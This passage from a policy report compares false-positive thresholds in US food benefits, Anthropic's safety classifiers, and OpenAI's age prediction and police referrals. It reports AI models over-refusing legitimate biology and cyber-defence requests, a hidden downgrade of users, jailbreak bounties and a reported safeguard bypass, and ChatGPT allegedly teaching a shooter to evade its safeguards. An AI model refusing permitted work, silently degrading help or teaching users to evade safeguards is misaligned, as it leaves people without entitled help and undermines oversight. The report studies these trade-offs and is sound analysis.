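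The formula is more favourable to households already on the programme. An underpayment raises the rate more than an equal overpayment because it also shrinks the total that USDA divides by. In a state with a 10% rate, underpaying one family by $100 raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122. A state unsure of the exact amount is therefore better off paying slightly too much than slightly too little.

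### Whether states are doing it

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, with declines in every state except Alaska, although unemployment rose slightly. A fall was likely even without cost sharing, because numbers were already declining slowly and the 2025 law also extended work requirements and ended eligibility for some refugees.

Arizona, where the caseload halved, provides the strongest evidence of people losing benefits over paperwork. Applicants reported needing a signed statement from someone who could confirm that no one else lived with them. Until the state changed the policy, it apparently refused people without this proof even when it had no reason to doubt them. Others couldn't get through on the phone or waited months for a decision. The new work rules can't explain most of the decline, because the number of children on SNAP fell by 26.3%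 between July and November 2025 and the number of adults by 24.5%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*. But Arizona had also laid off hundreds of eligibility workers shortly before the law passed, which would have caused delays whatever the penalty.

Corinth tested whether the pattern holds across the country. States with a 2024 error rate between 6% and 13.33% had the most to gain from cutting errors in 2026. States above 13.33% had a reason to keep their rate high, and those below 6% had fewer errors to fix. If the penalty was driving people off the programme, participation should have fallen most in the middle group.

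| Payment error rate in fiscal 2024 | Average change in caseload, June 2025 to April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Under 6% | −7.0% |
| 6% to 13.33% | −10.3% (−9.0% without Arizona) |
| Over 13.33% | −7.2% |

The differences were not statistically significant, and they disappeared when Corinth gave larger states more weight. This is evidence against the idea that states cut people off in proportion to what they stood to save. It is weaker evidence against a general effect because, as Corinth acknowledges, comparing groups of states can't reveal an effect common to all of them. Even states with nothing to gain in 2026 had reason to tighten their checks early, because no state knew its 2025 rate until June 2026 and all will face the normal bands by fiscal 2030. Georgia now makes most households prove their eligibility twice as often, although its rate has been above 13.33% in both years.

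The error rate for refusals and closures rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 38% in 2018 and 45% in 2023, a period when only payment errors carried a fine. These figures don't settle whether the fines led to more wrongful refusals, because much of the rise came before Congress abolished the bonuses and the rate also counts faulty letters. The latest rates, for 2024, predate the new law. Arizona's was 28.85%, well below the national figure, so the state's later troubles would have been hard to predict from it.

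### Accuracy as protection

Supporters of the penalty argue that payment errors also hurt poor people. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, writes that improper payments affect low-income households most. An underpaid family goes short of food, and underpayments came to about $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025. An overpaid family has to return the excess even if the agency made the mistake. This is much milder than the Dutch practice of reclaiming a whole year's allowance, but a family that has already spent an extra $600 in benefits on groceries may struggle to repay it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the cost sharing, agrees that accurate payments help families avoid such debts.

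The disagreement is about how states will become more accurate. Better training and software can reduce both kinds of error. New Jersey cut its error rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in one year, mostly before the law passed, and its caseload then fell by 4.6%, less than half the national decline. But new caseworkers often need a year or more to learn the rules, and new systems can take several years to introduce. The same law also cut the federal share of running costs from 50% to 25%, starting in October 2026. Asking applicants for another document is quicker, and the applicants do most of the work.

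State and local officials from both parties have asked for more time. The text of a new farm bill in December 2026 would give them two more years, moving the first payments from fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2030, according to Curtis (2026), in *Farm Bill Would Delay States' Payments for SNAP Error Rates*. Congress had not yet approved the bill. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues against a delay because it would let high-error states keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits. Under the current formula, each state's share in fiscal 2030 depends on its error rate for fiscal 2027. Unless the bill also changes the formula, the first payments after a delay would depend on cases that states have been handling since October 2026.

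## Refusal thresholds in AI models: Anthropic's safety classifiers

A state that wants a lower payment error rate can turn away applicants it isn't sure about, and a company that runs an AI model can treat questions in much the same way. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does this with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that score what a user asks and what the model answers. If a score is above a threshold, the system blocks the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. Refusing or rerouting a harmless request is a false positive.

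*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its safety classifiers. The company writes lists of harmful and harmless topics, which it calls a constitution. In the one for chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers to tell them apart. One classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer while the model is writing it and estimates, after every word or piece of a word, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. It cuts the answer off once the estimate passes the threshold, so a long answer has more chances than a short one to be cut off by mistake.

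### From 44% of traffic to 0.05%

Anthropic built the classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that bypass a model's safeguards. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field, because an untrained person would need help with many steps to make a weapon.

For the prototype, Anthropic set the thresholds to catch as much as possible. It invited 405 people to attack the system, asked them to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the 113 reports contained even half-detailed answers to all ten questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, which was too much for a commercial product.

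With better training data and new thresholds, a later version refused about 1.74% of that traffic. It also stopped a larger share of a sample of the original attacks, though nobody had attacked that version directly. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

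For the chemical weapons version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on refusals. One limit was at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a public collection of longer chats. Another was at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. This follows Neyman and Pearson's approach of capping one type of error and minimising the other. Anthropic therefore didn't have to state how bad a missed harmful request would be, but the limits imply a judgement about it.

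A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs.

| Design | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, with separate checks of request and answer | 0.073% | 100 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150 | 9 |
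| Cheap check first, expensive check for flagged cases | 0.036% | 28 | 9 |
| Same, with a first check built into the model | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5 |

The last design made most of the computing savings by using two thresholds. Its first check uses signals that the model already produces, so it needs almost no extra computing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second check, and the system refuses only what the second check also flags. Anthropic could set the first threshold very low because wrongly flagging harmless traffic there uses only a little more computing, and the user never notices.

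Measured per request, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Cunningham and colleagues present a larger fall, from 0.38% the year before to 0.05%, but the older figure is a share of conversations, each of which can contain many requests. The gain in protection is also uncertain, because attackers found only 13 serious weaknesses in the older design and one in the newest. At the old rate, they would have been expected to find three or four in their 198,000 attempts on the newest design, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. No attacker got past the newest design on all eight target questions. Experts outside the bounty programme had done so with the third design, but only with substantial effort.

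### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Nobody has published the share of Claude's users who are trying to make a weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifiers catch every one.

| Per million requests | 2025 prototype | Later 2025 version | Newest design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | 440,000 | 17,400 | 500 |
| Harmful | 10 | 10 | 10 |
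| Harmless but refused | 439,990 | 17,390 | 490 |
| Precision | 0.002% | 0.06% | 2% |

Even with the newest design, 98% of refusals are of harmless requests, although the false positive rate is under 0.05%. A service handling 100 million requests a day would wrongly refuse about 49,000 of them. For half of the refusals to be correct, one request in 4,000 would have to be harmful. If one in a million were harmful, 99.8% of the refusals would be mistakes.

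A precision of 2%, or ten correct flags out of 500, would be a scandal in a benefit office. Whether it is acceptable in a weapons classifier depends on what the ten caught requests could have led to.

### When a miss could kill many people

Under the cost rule, the system should block a request when the chance that it is harmful exceeds C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). This example assumes that a wrongful block costs the user $10 in lost time, that the harm to prevent is an attack that kills a million people, and that each life is worth $10 million. The attack then costs $10 trillion. Most harmful requests would never lead to an attack, so the cost of a miss also depends on the chance that a single answer determines whether one happens.

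| Chance that one harmful answer leads to the attack | Expected cost of a miss | Block if the chance of harm is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | $1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Every row supports a low threshold, but the rows differ in how low it should be. Even in the last row, the system should block requests that are almost 99% likely to be harmless. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the first row means blocking even a request the company knows nothing about, which amounts to not releasing the model. Under the second row, the system should block requests at least ten times as likely to be harmful as the average request, and under the third, at least a thousand times as likely.

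Evidence is little help in choosing between the rows. There is no series of AI-assisted mass killings from which to estimate the chance in the first column, and experts could disagree about it by a factor of 10,000 without any of them being obviously wrong. The scores are also hard to check. To find out whether one in 10,000 requests with a given score is harmful, someone would have to correctly label many tens of thousands of such requests, including those from people who hid their purpose.

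Small probabilities can also count against blocking. Suppose a wrongly blocked biologist has a one in 10 million chance of delaying a drug that would have saved 1,000 lives. On the same valuation, that adds $1,000 to the cost of a wrongful block, and the threshold in the second row rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. Anyone allowed to make up the small probability can therefore get any threshold they like. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver.

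The harm from answering a dangerous request is also limited to what the model adds to the help an attacker could get elsewhere. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 15 plainly harmful biology requests to 19 models, five times each. All four Claude models refused every time, but Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused only once in 75 tries. A refusal by Claude prevents little if one of those models can give the same help, but it may prevent a great deal if only Claude can.

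### How Anthropic set the threshold for Fable 5

Anthropic relied on this last distinction when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model could give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic gave no probabilities, but judged that the consequences of misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It therefore launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

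In cybersecurity, Anthropic added what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic also published the categories that the classifiers should distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
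| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block until the company can tell who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

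Wrongful blocks are a particular problem here because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, and defenders can't fix a flaw they haven't found.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model. Amazon researchers had reported a way past the safeguards, and Anthropic, which couldn't check its users' nationality, suspended access for everyone. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that much weaker models could also do, so by the company's own account this miss did very little harm. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. As with the Bulgarian fraud in the Netherlands, one conspicuous false negative led to a stricter system that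 burdened people who had nothing to do with it.

### Making a wrongful block cheaper

Fable 5's classifiers usually pass a flagged request to a weaker Claude model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tell the user. Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal and reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. If a typical session has 20 requests, 5% of sessions corresponds to roughly 0.26% of requests, about five times the rate of the earlier weapons classifier. The cost rule can justify this higher rate. If rerouting cuts the harm of wrongly flagging a request from $10 to $1, the right threshold falls to about a tenth of what it was. The method works only while the substitute is too weak to be dangerous, and each new generation of substitutes is stronger.

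According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch to a weaker model. The rest of the conversation then stays with that model unless the user switches back. Developers who connect their own software to Claude have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology classifier stops, so a biologist whose request is blocked by mistake still pays for it. Anthropic says that charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that these categories have its lowest false positive rates.

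At first, Anthropic hid one kind of rerouting. When users asked Fable 5 for help building advanced AI models, the system could give them weaker help without telling them. Researchers complained, and Fortune (2026) reported within days that Anthropic would make the switch visible. Anthropic's explanation, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrow and cause very few false positives. Poland's labour ministry had made a similar case for keeping its formula secret. Anthropic now calls its choice "the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know that a switch has happened can't complain about it, so Anthropic would have heard little about its false positives.

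Vetting users reduces errors by lowering the odds that a request is malicious. Suppose a question about a toxin has a one in 5,000 chance of being malicious when it comes from an anonymous account, and a one in 500,000 chance when it comes from a vetted user. A system that blocks requests above a threshold of one in 10,000 should block the first and answer the second, even if the wording is identical. Anthropic vets users for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it offers alongside Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes, which relax the safeguards that affect their work.

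Vetting also produces false positives, because some honest people don't qualify or don't apply. An earlier model, Mythos 5.1, was at first available only to a set of US organisations. A student or a small laboratory abroad will probably find it harder than a large company to prove good intentions, much as families in Arizona with unusual circumstances found it harder to prove their household size.

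OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most useful answer that stays within its safety rules, so a question about a dangerous pathogen might get a general explanation without laboratory steps. An honest user who triggers the caution by mistake loses some detail, and a malicious user who gets past it should learn less. The detail that honest users lose is hard to measure. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged and left things out on sensitive biology requests, and a simple refusal rate counts such answers as compliance.

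### Who loses by the blocks

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all requests, including recipes, homework and computer code. If all of those refusals fell on research biology, and research biology made up 0.2% of requests, a quarter of research biology requests would be refused. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for overall traffic. Researchers therefore test over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with questions from the affected fields or with harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

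XSTest, the first benchmark for this purpose, has 250 such questions. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) used it to compare add-on defences for language models. It found that very cautious defences often refused harmless questions, that rule-based filters were the worst, and that the same defence behaved very differently on different models. Benchmarks like XSTest exaggerate how often ordinary users meet refusals, because their questions are chosen as likely to provoke them, so they are more useful for comparing models.

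RefusalBench controls for subject matter. Its main part has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or other tightly regulated agent. On identical prompts, models' refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Whether a request went through Anthropic's service strongly predicted refusal, and nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited the same safety policy. This suggests that they came from a general filter rather than the model's judgement of each case.

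Weidener and colleagues rank the models by Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on the most sensitive version minus the refusal rate on the harmless one. xAI's Grok 4.20 came first with 0.787, although it was only seventh in total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than its predecessors without refusing more of the sensitive requests, so its extra refusals were of harmless requests. Youden's J is the sum of sensitivity and specificity, minus one, and Austria's job-seeker model used the same sum. Youden's J doesn't account for how rare harmful requests are or how bad a miss would be. It also counts refusing the sensitive version as correct, but those tasks had a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could become an antidote.

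*BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models as safety screeners that judge whether biological sequences are dangerous. The table shows how often the models refused to assess the sequences.

| Model | Refused to examine toxins | Refused to examine harmless sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Haiku 4.5 refused nothing, so it approved every toxin, like the agency that flags nobody. Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8. It also refused slightly more toxins, but that difference could be due to chance. If one sequence in 100 were a toxin, choosing Sonnet 5 over Opus 4.8 would give laboratories about 480 more wrongful refusals for each extra toxin refused.

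Computer defenders have the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, so every refusal was a false positive. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals, and 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed those statements from refused requests and tried the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers can claim authorisation too, so an unverified claim is weak evidence, but it's odd for it to count against the user. The models date from 2024, and the results may not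 hold for current ones.

Campbell and colleagues argue that the burden of refusals falls mainly on defenders, because attackers can choose models without such safeguards. Refusals also disrupt automated work more than conversation, because a person can rephrase a refused question, while a ten-step protein design program may stop at the fourth step.

Anthropic has acknowledged that many users call Fable's safeguards overly broad. It says it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months until it had better classifiers. Launching with these safeguards left biologists little worse off than a delay would have, because they could still use the older models, and everybody else got the new one sooner. That argument gets weaker as the months pass, and Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable 5.2 for professional biology research or drug development.

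Anthropic has an incentive to reduce blocks that a benefit office lacks, since blocked users can take their money elsewhere, and it has cut the number quickly. In August 2026, it rewrote the biology constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September, makes a narrower claim, giving 85% as the reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. It also reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, which Fable 5 often couldn't do. Anthropic says the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 are still more likely to trigger than those on the weaker Opus 5.

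Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". A pharmacologist whose drug-design question goes to a weaker model is not a false positive in Anthropic's figures, because the company meant to reroute such questions. Under this report's definition the case is a false positive, because the pharmacologist did nothing wrong and got a worse answer, but no published rate includes it.

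## Intervention thresholds in ChatGPT: age estimates and police referrals

A user whose question sets off one of Anthropic's classifiers can usually start a new conversation and ask about something else. OpenAI also makes decisions about users themselves. It estimates whether ChatGPT users are under 18 and gives those it judges to be minors a restricted version. It also reports some users to the police when their conversations suggest they are about to hurt someone. In these systems, a false positive is an adult OpenAI treats as a minor, or a harmless person it reports. A false negative is a minor it treats as an adult, or a dangerous person it doesn't report.

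### When in doubt, under 18

OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025) that it would give people the under-18 version of ChatGPT if it wasn't confident about their age or lacked information. The system began running in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics they talk about. Estimates can change, so OpenAI may move an adult into the restricted version after a long period of normal use, even if they gave their date of birth.

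Since August 2026, the restricted version has been ChatGPT for Teens. It reduces graphic violence and blocks romantic role play. It also steers users towards guided study if they seem to want a shortcut with their homework (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

OpenAI doesn't state the probability at which it treats an account as a minor's, so outsiders can't work out how it weighs missing a minor against wrongly restricting an adult.

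When a new age estimate moves an adult to the teen version of ChatGPT, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Verification isn't open to every account, but OpenAI says adults in this situation can use it at any time. Adults who don't want to show their face or ID can keep using the teen version indefinitely.

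### Which age errors anyone can count

The only publicly reported error rate is for minors mistaken for adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the age-estimation system at one point made this error about 12% of the time. About 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean 12 million teenagers misclassified as adults. The actual number is probably lower, because teenagers who give their real age get the teen version whatever the model estimates. OpenAI replied that its model performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

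The 12% miss rate for minors is hard to interpret without the matching error rate for adults, since a company could miss no minors by treating everybody as one. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no number for adults wrongly placed in the teen version when it described a strengthened model in October. If there were seven adults for every teenager and the model misjudged 5% of the adults, then for every 100 teenagers it would place 88 teenagers and 35 adults in the teen version. More than a quarter of the accounts there would belong to adults.

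TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who objected less to the extra click than to giving more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age. These adults notice the mistake and have a reason to correct it. When OpenAI wrongly moves a teenager to the adult version, a linked parent may get a notification, but only the teenager can verify their age (OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*). Correcting the mistake therefore depends on someone who may well prefer the adult version.

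The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what the adult version allows. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" for erotic conversations, and its council of eight wellbeing advisers unanimously objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, they feared unhealthy emotional dependence and expected minors to get around the protections. OpenAI postponed the feature in March 2026. If it launches, missing a minor will do more harm, so under the cost rule the company should lower its cut-off and accept that more adults will have to show identification.

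The harm from wrongly restricting adults has been growing too. In October, OpenAI said that the teen version would give less practical information about weapons and security systems, even to users who showed no sign of violent intent. A hunter or locksmith misclassified as a teenager would lose answers relevant to their work. OpenAI also shows no adverts in the teen version, so it loses some revenue on each adult it misclassifies.

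Identifying a user as a minor doesn't guarantee that the protections work. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit from around the time OpenAI introduced its system, found that chatbots could estimate a user's age but did nothing when they identified a child. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the family media nonprofit Common Sense Media, reported that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI responded that the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). If alerts normally went out in half of these cases, 13 misses in a row would happen about once in 8,000 tries, so bad luck doesn't explain the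 result. Alerts might still work better on real accounts with a longer history.

### The standard for calling the police

OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes several stages before that. Automated tools flag accounts, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Each stage has its own threshold, and the threshold for a ban is lower than for a police referral.

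An account that fell between those two thresholds belonged to the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's system had flagged the account in June 2025, and staff had reviewed it. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning" that would have justified a referral. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, cites press reports that about a dozen employees had looked at the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*,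 2026).

After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the shooter had opened a second account. The company had considered the shooter dangerous enough to ban, but the ban left it unable to track them, and it had told nobody else.

Solomon called the case a "failure" and said after meeting the company on 24 February that all options were open, including legislation. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said he believed a call to the police would have prevented the shooting (*OpenAI vows safety policy changes after Tumbler Ridge shooting*). He may be right, but officers would have needed grounds to act in the summer of 2025, and their intervention would have had to remain effective for about eight months.

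Two days after the meeting, O'Leary promised the government a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems. She disclosed that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring users to police. It no longer expected a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and under the new criteria it would have referred the account it banned in June. Some of the loosening had begun "several months" earlier, so the shooting can't have caused all of it. If the criteria that would have led to a referral were in force before February, OpenAI evidently hadn't applied them to users it had already banned.

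The wording of OpenAI's published policy changed less than the amount of evidence the company required in practice. Edelson quotes the earlier policy as requiring an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, which is close to the April text.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised OpenAI for leaving the case out of a safety post that the company published a few days later. Victims' families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). In September, the province also sued in California, and its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Later that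 week, after an American journalist revealed some of the conversations, the federal government said they raised "serious questions". According to the journalist's report, ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). If so, a lower referral threshold would address only part of what went wrong.

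### Why one miss moves the threshold

After an attack, everyone can see that the company missed the attacker and when it decided not to act, and in hindsight the account looks like an obvious case. Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and OpenAI hasn't published that number. Mistaken reports are harder to see, because the people affected are scattered across many countries and few would want to make their conversations public.

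Successful referrals are also hard to recognise. If the police talk to someone and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. A company may never learn that it refers too many people, but if it refers too few, it will eventually be publicly linked to a disaster. Officials had a strong reason to demand stricter action and little information about whom it would affect, as in the Netherlands after the Bulgarian fraud of 2013.

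The numbers in this example of the trade-off are all hypothetical. Suppose staff review 100,000 flagged accounts a year, and one in 1,000 belongs to somebody who will attack people unless stopped. The company can choose between two standards for police referral.

| | Strict standard | Looser standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future attackers referred | 20 | 50 |
| Future attackers missed (false negatives) | 80 | 50 |
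| Harmless people referred (false positives) | 200 | 3,000 |
| Precision | 9% | 1.6% |
| Police time, at 10 hours a case | 2,200 hours | 30,500 hours |

The looser standard refers 30 more attackers and 2,800 more harmless people, or about 93 harmless people for each attacker. Police won't stop every attacker referred to them. If they stop one in three, 280 more harmless people are referred for each additional attack prevented. Many people would accept that if a referral meant a short, polite visit, but they might not if it meant a night in a cell, and OpenAI doesn't control which happens.

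### Distress, privacy and police time

OpenAI's main argument for a high threshold, in a statement that Edelson quotes, was that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. One frightening visit is plainly a small harm beside eight deaths, as the victims' side can reply, but a threshold applies to everybody who looks similar.

Some of those people are ill. Obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, can bring unwanted thoughts of hurting others, which horrify the person who has them. Someone who confides such thoughts to a chatbot may look like a person fixating on violence, and may stop confiding in anyone if the police are sent. OpenAI's newer measures are milder. In October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user fixates on seriously harming someone, and that the company might temporarily pause the account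 if this happened repeatedly. Milder consequences can justify a lower threshold, but a person in crisis would still lose the conversation. The American Psychological Association advises families to take such crises to qualified people instead of chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). This is sound advice, but it only helps families who have access to a qualified person.

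Users can lose privacy without being referred to the police, because a human reviewer may read the conversations of any account that the automated tools flag. Lowering the threshold for flagging therefore exposes many people whom OpenAI will never report. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions the company's premise that safety and privacy must conflict, and notes that others have used child safety as a reason to weaken privacy protections.

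OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, so outsiders can't tell how far the threshold has moved. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of the year, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as the police referrals. Police forces could probably handle 200 cases spread over several countries, but they could not treat tens of thousands of doubtful ones as urgent.

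OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots and gave links to two news reports. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information on. The man spent 54 days in custody and went home on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was describing.

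His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal in deciding whether someone was planning a murder or playing out a story. OpenAI has promised a safety report with "relevant data" every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing how many of the people it reports turn out to be harmless.

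## Who sets thresholds, who pays for errors and how people respond

The table compares the eight cases. The error accepted is the one that became more likely because the threshold was set to avoid the other.

| Case | What the system did to people | Who set the threshold, and by what rule | Error accepted | Who paid | How to correct a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, job seekers | Would have cut support for people with high or low scores | Employment service and its contractor: fixed chances of finding work | False negatives | Job seekers left without help; the agency, for wasted places | Adviser could override the score |
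| Poland, job seekers | Kept two of three profiles out of most programmes | Labour ministry: points tuned to produce fixed shares | Unknown, because nobody defined who needed help | Job seekers in the wrong profile | Caseworker could change the profile; no separate appeal |
| Netherlands, childcare allowance | Sent claims for checks that could end in repaying a year's money | Benefits office: as many high scores as staff could check | False positives | Parents; years later the state, through compensation | Objection, then court |
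| Amsterdam, welfare | Sent applications for investigation | City officials: a score above 0.56 | False positives | Honest applicants | Employee could drop the flag before an investigation |
| Jharkhand, food rations | Refused grain without a fingerprint match | State government: a linked number and a matching print | False positives | Genuine cardholders | One-time password by phone, which few could use |
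| United States, food benefits | Refused or closed cases that lacked proof | State agencies, facing federal charges for payment errors | False positives | Eligible families | Hearing or new application |
| Anthropic, dangerous requests | Blocked requests or sent them to a weaker model | Anthropic: limits on refusals, later a deliberate safety margin | False positives | Biologists and computer defenders | Switch back, or apply for vetted access |
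| OpenAI, users | Put some adults in the teen version; reported some users to the police | OpenAI: an undisclosed age cut-off, and "imminent and credible" risk for the police | False positives on age; until recently, false negatives on police reports | Misjudged adults; victims of attacks nobody reported | Age check for adults; police and courts for those reported |

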